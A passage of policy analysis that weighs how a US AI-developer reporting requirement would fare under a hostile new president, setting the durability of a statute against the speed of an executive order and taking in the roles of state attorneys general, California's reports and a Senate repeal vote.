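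The new president could weaken even the durable version by installing an official who stopped bringing cases and began to raise the threshold to 10²⁷. To change the threshold, that official would have to publish a proposal and defend the reasons in court, which would probably take a year or more. In the meantime, state attorneys general could still sue, and most large developers would be preparing the same report for California anyway. Repeal would need 60 votes in the Senate, unless the president's party found a way around that requirement.

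The least certain part of this forecast is that insurers and customers would fight to keep the reports. If the reports were vague or late, nobody would object to losing them, and the durable version's survival would depend mainly on its legal form and on the states.

A statute would be less fragile than an executive order but much harder to pass. A president could issue an order within weeks, whereas Congress has yet to pass any of the AI safety bills before it. A government worried about accidents in the coming year might reasonably issue an order while asking Congress for a statute. The order would produce some reports for legislators to learn from, but it would also give opponents an early reason to organise.
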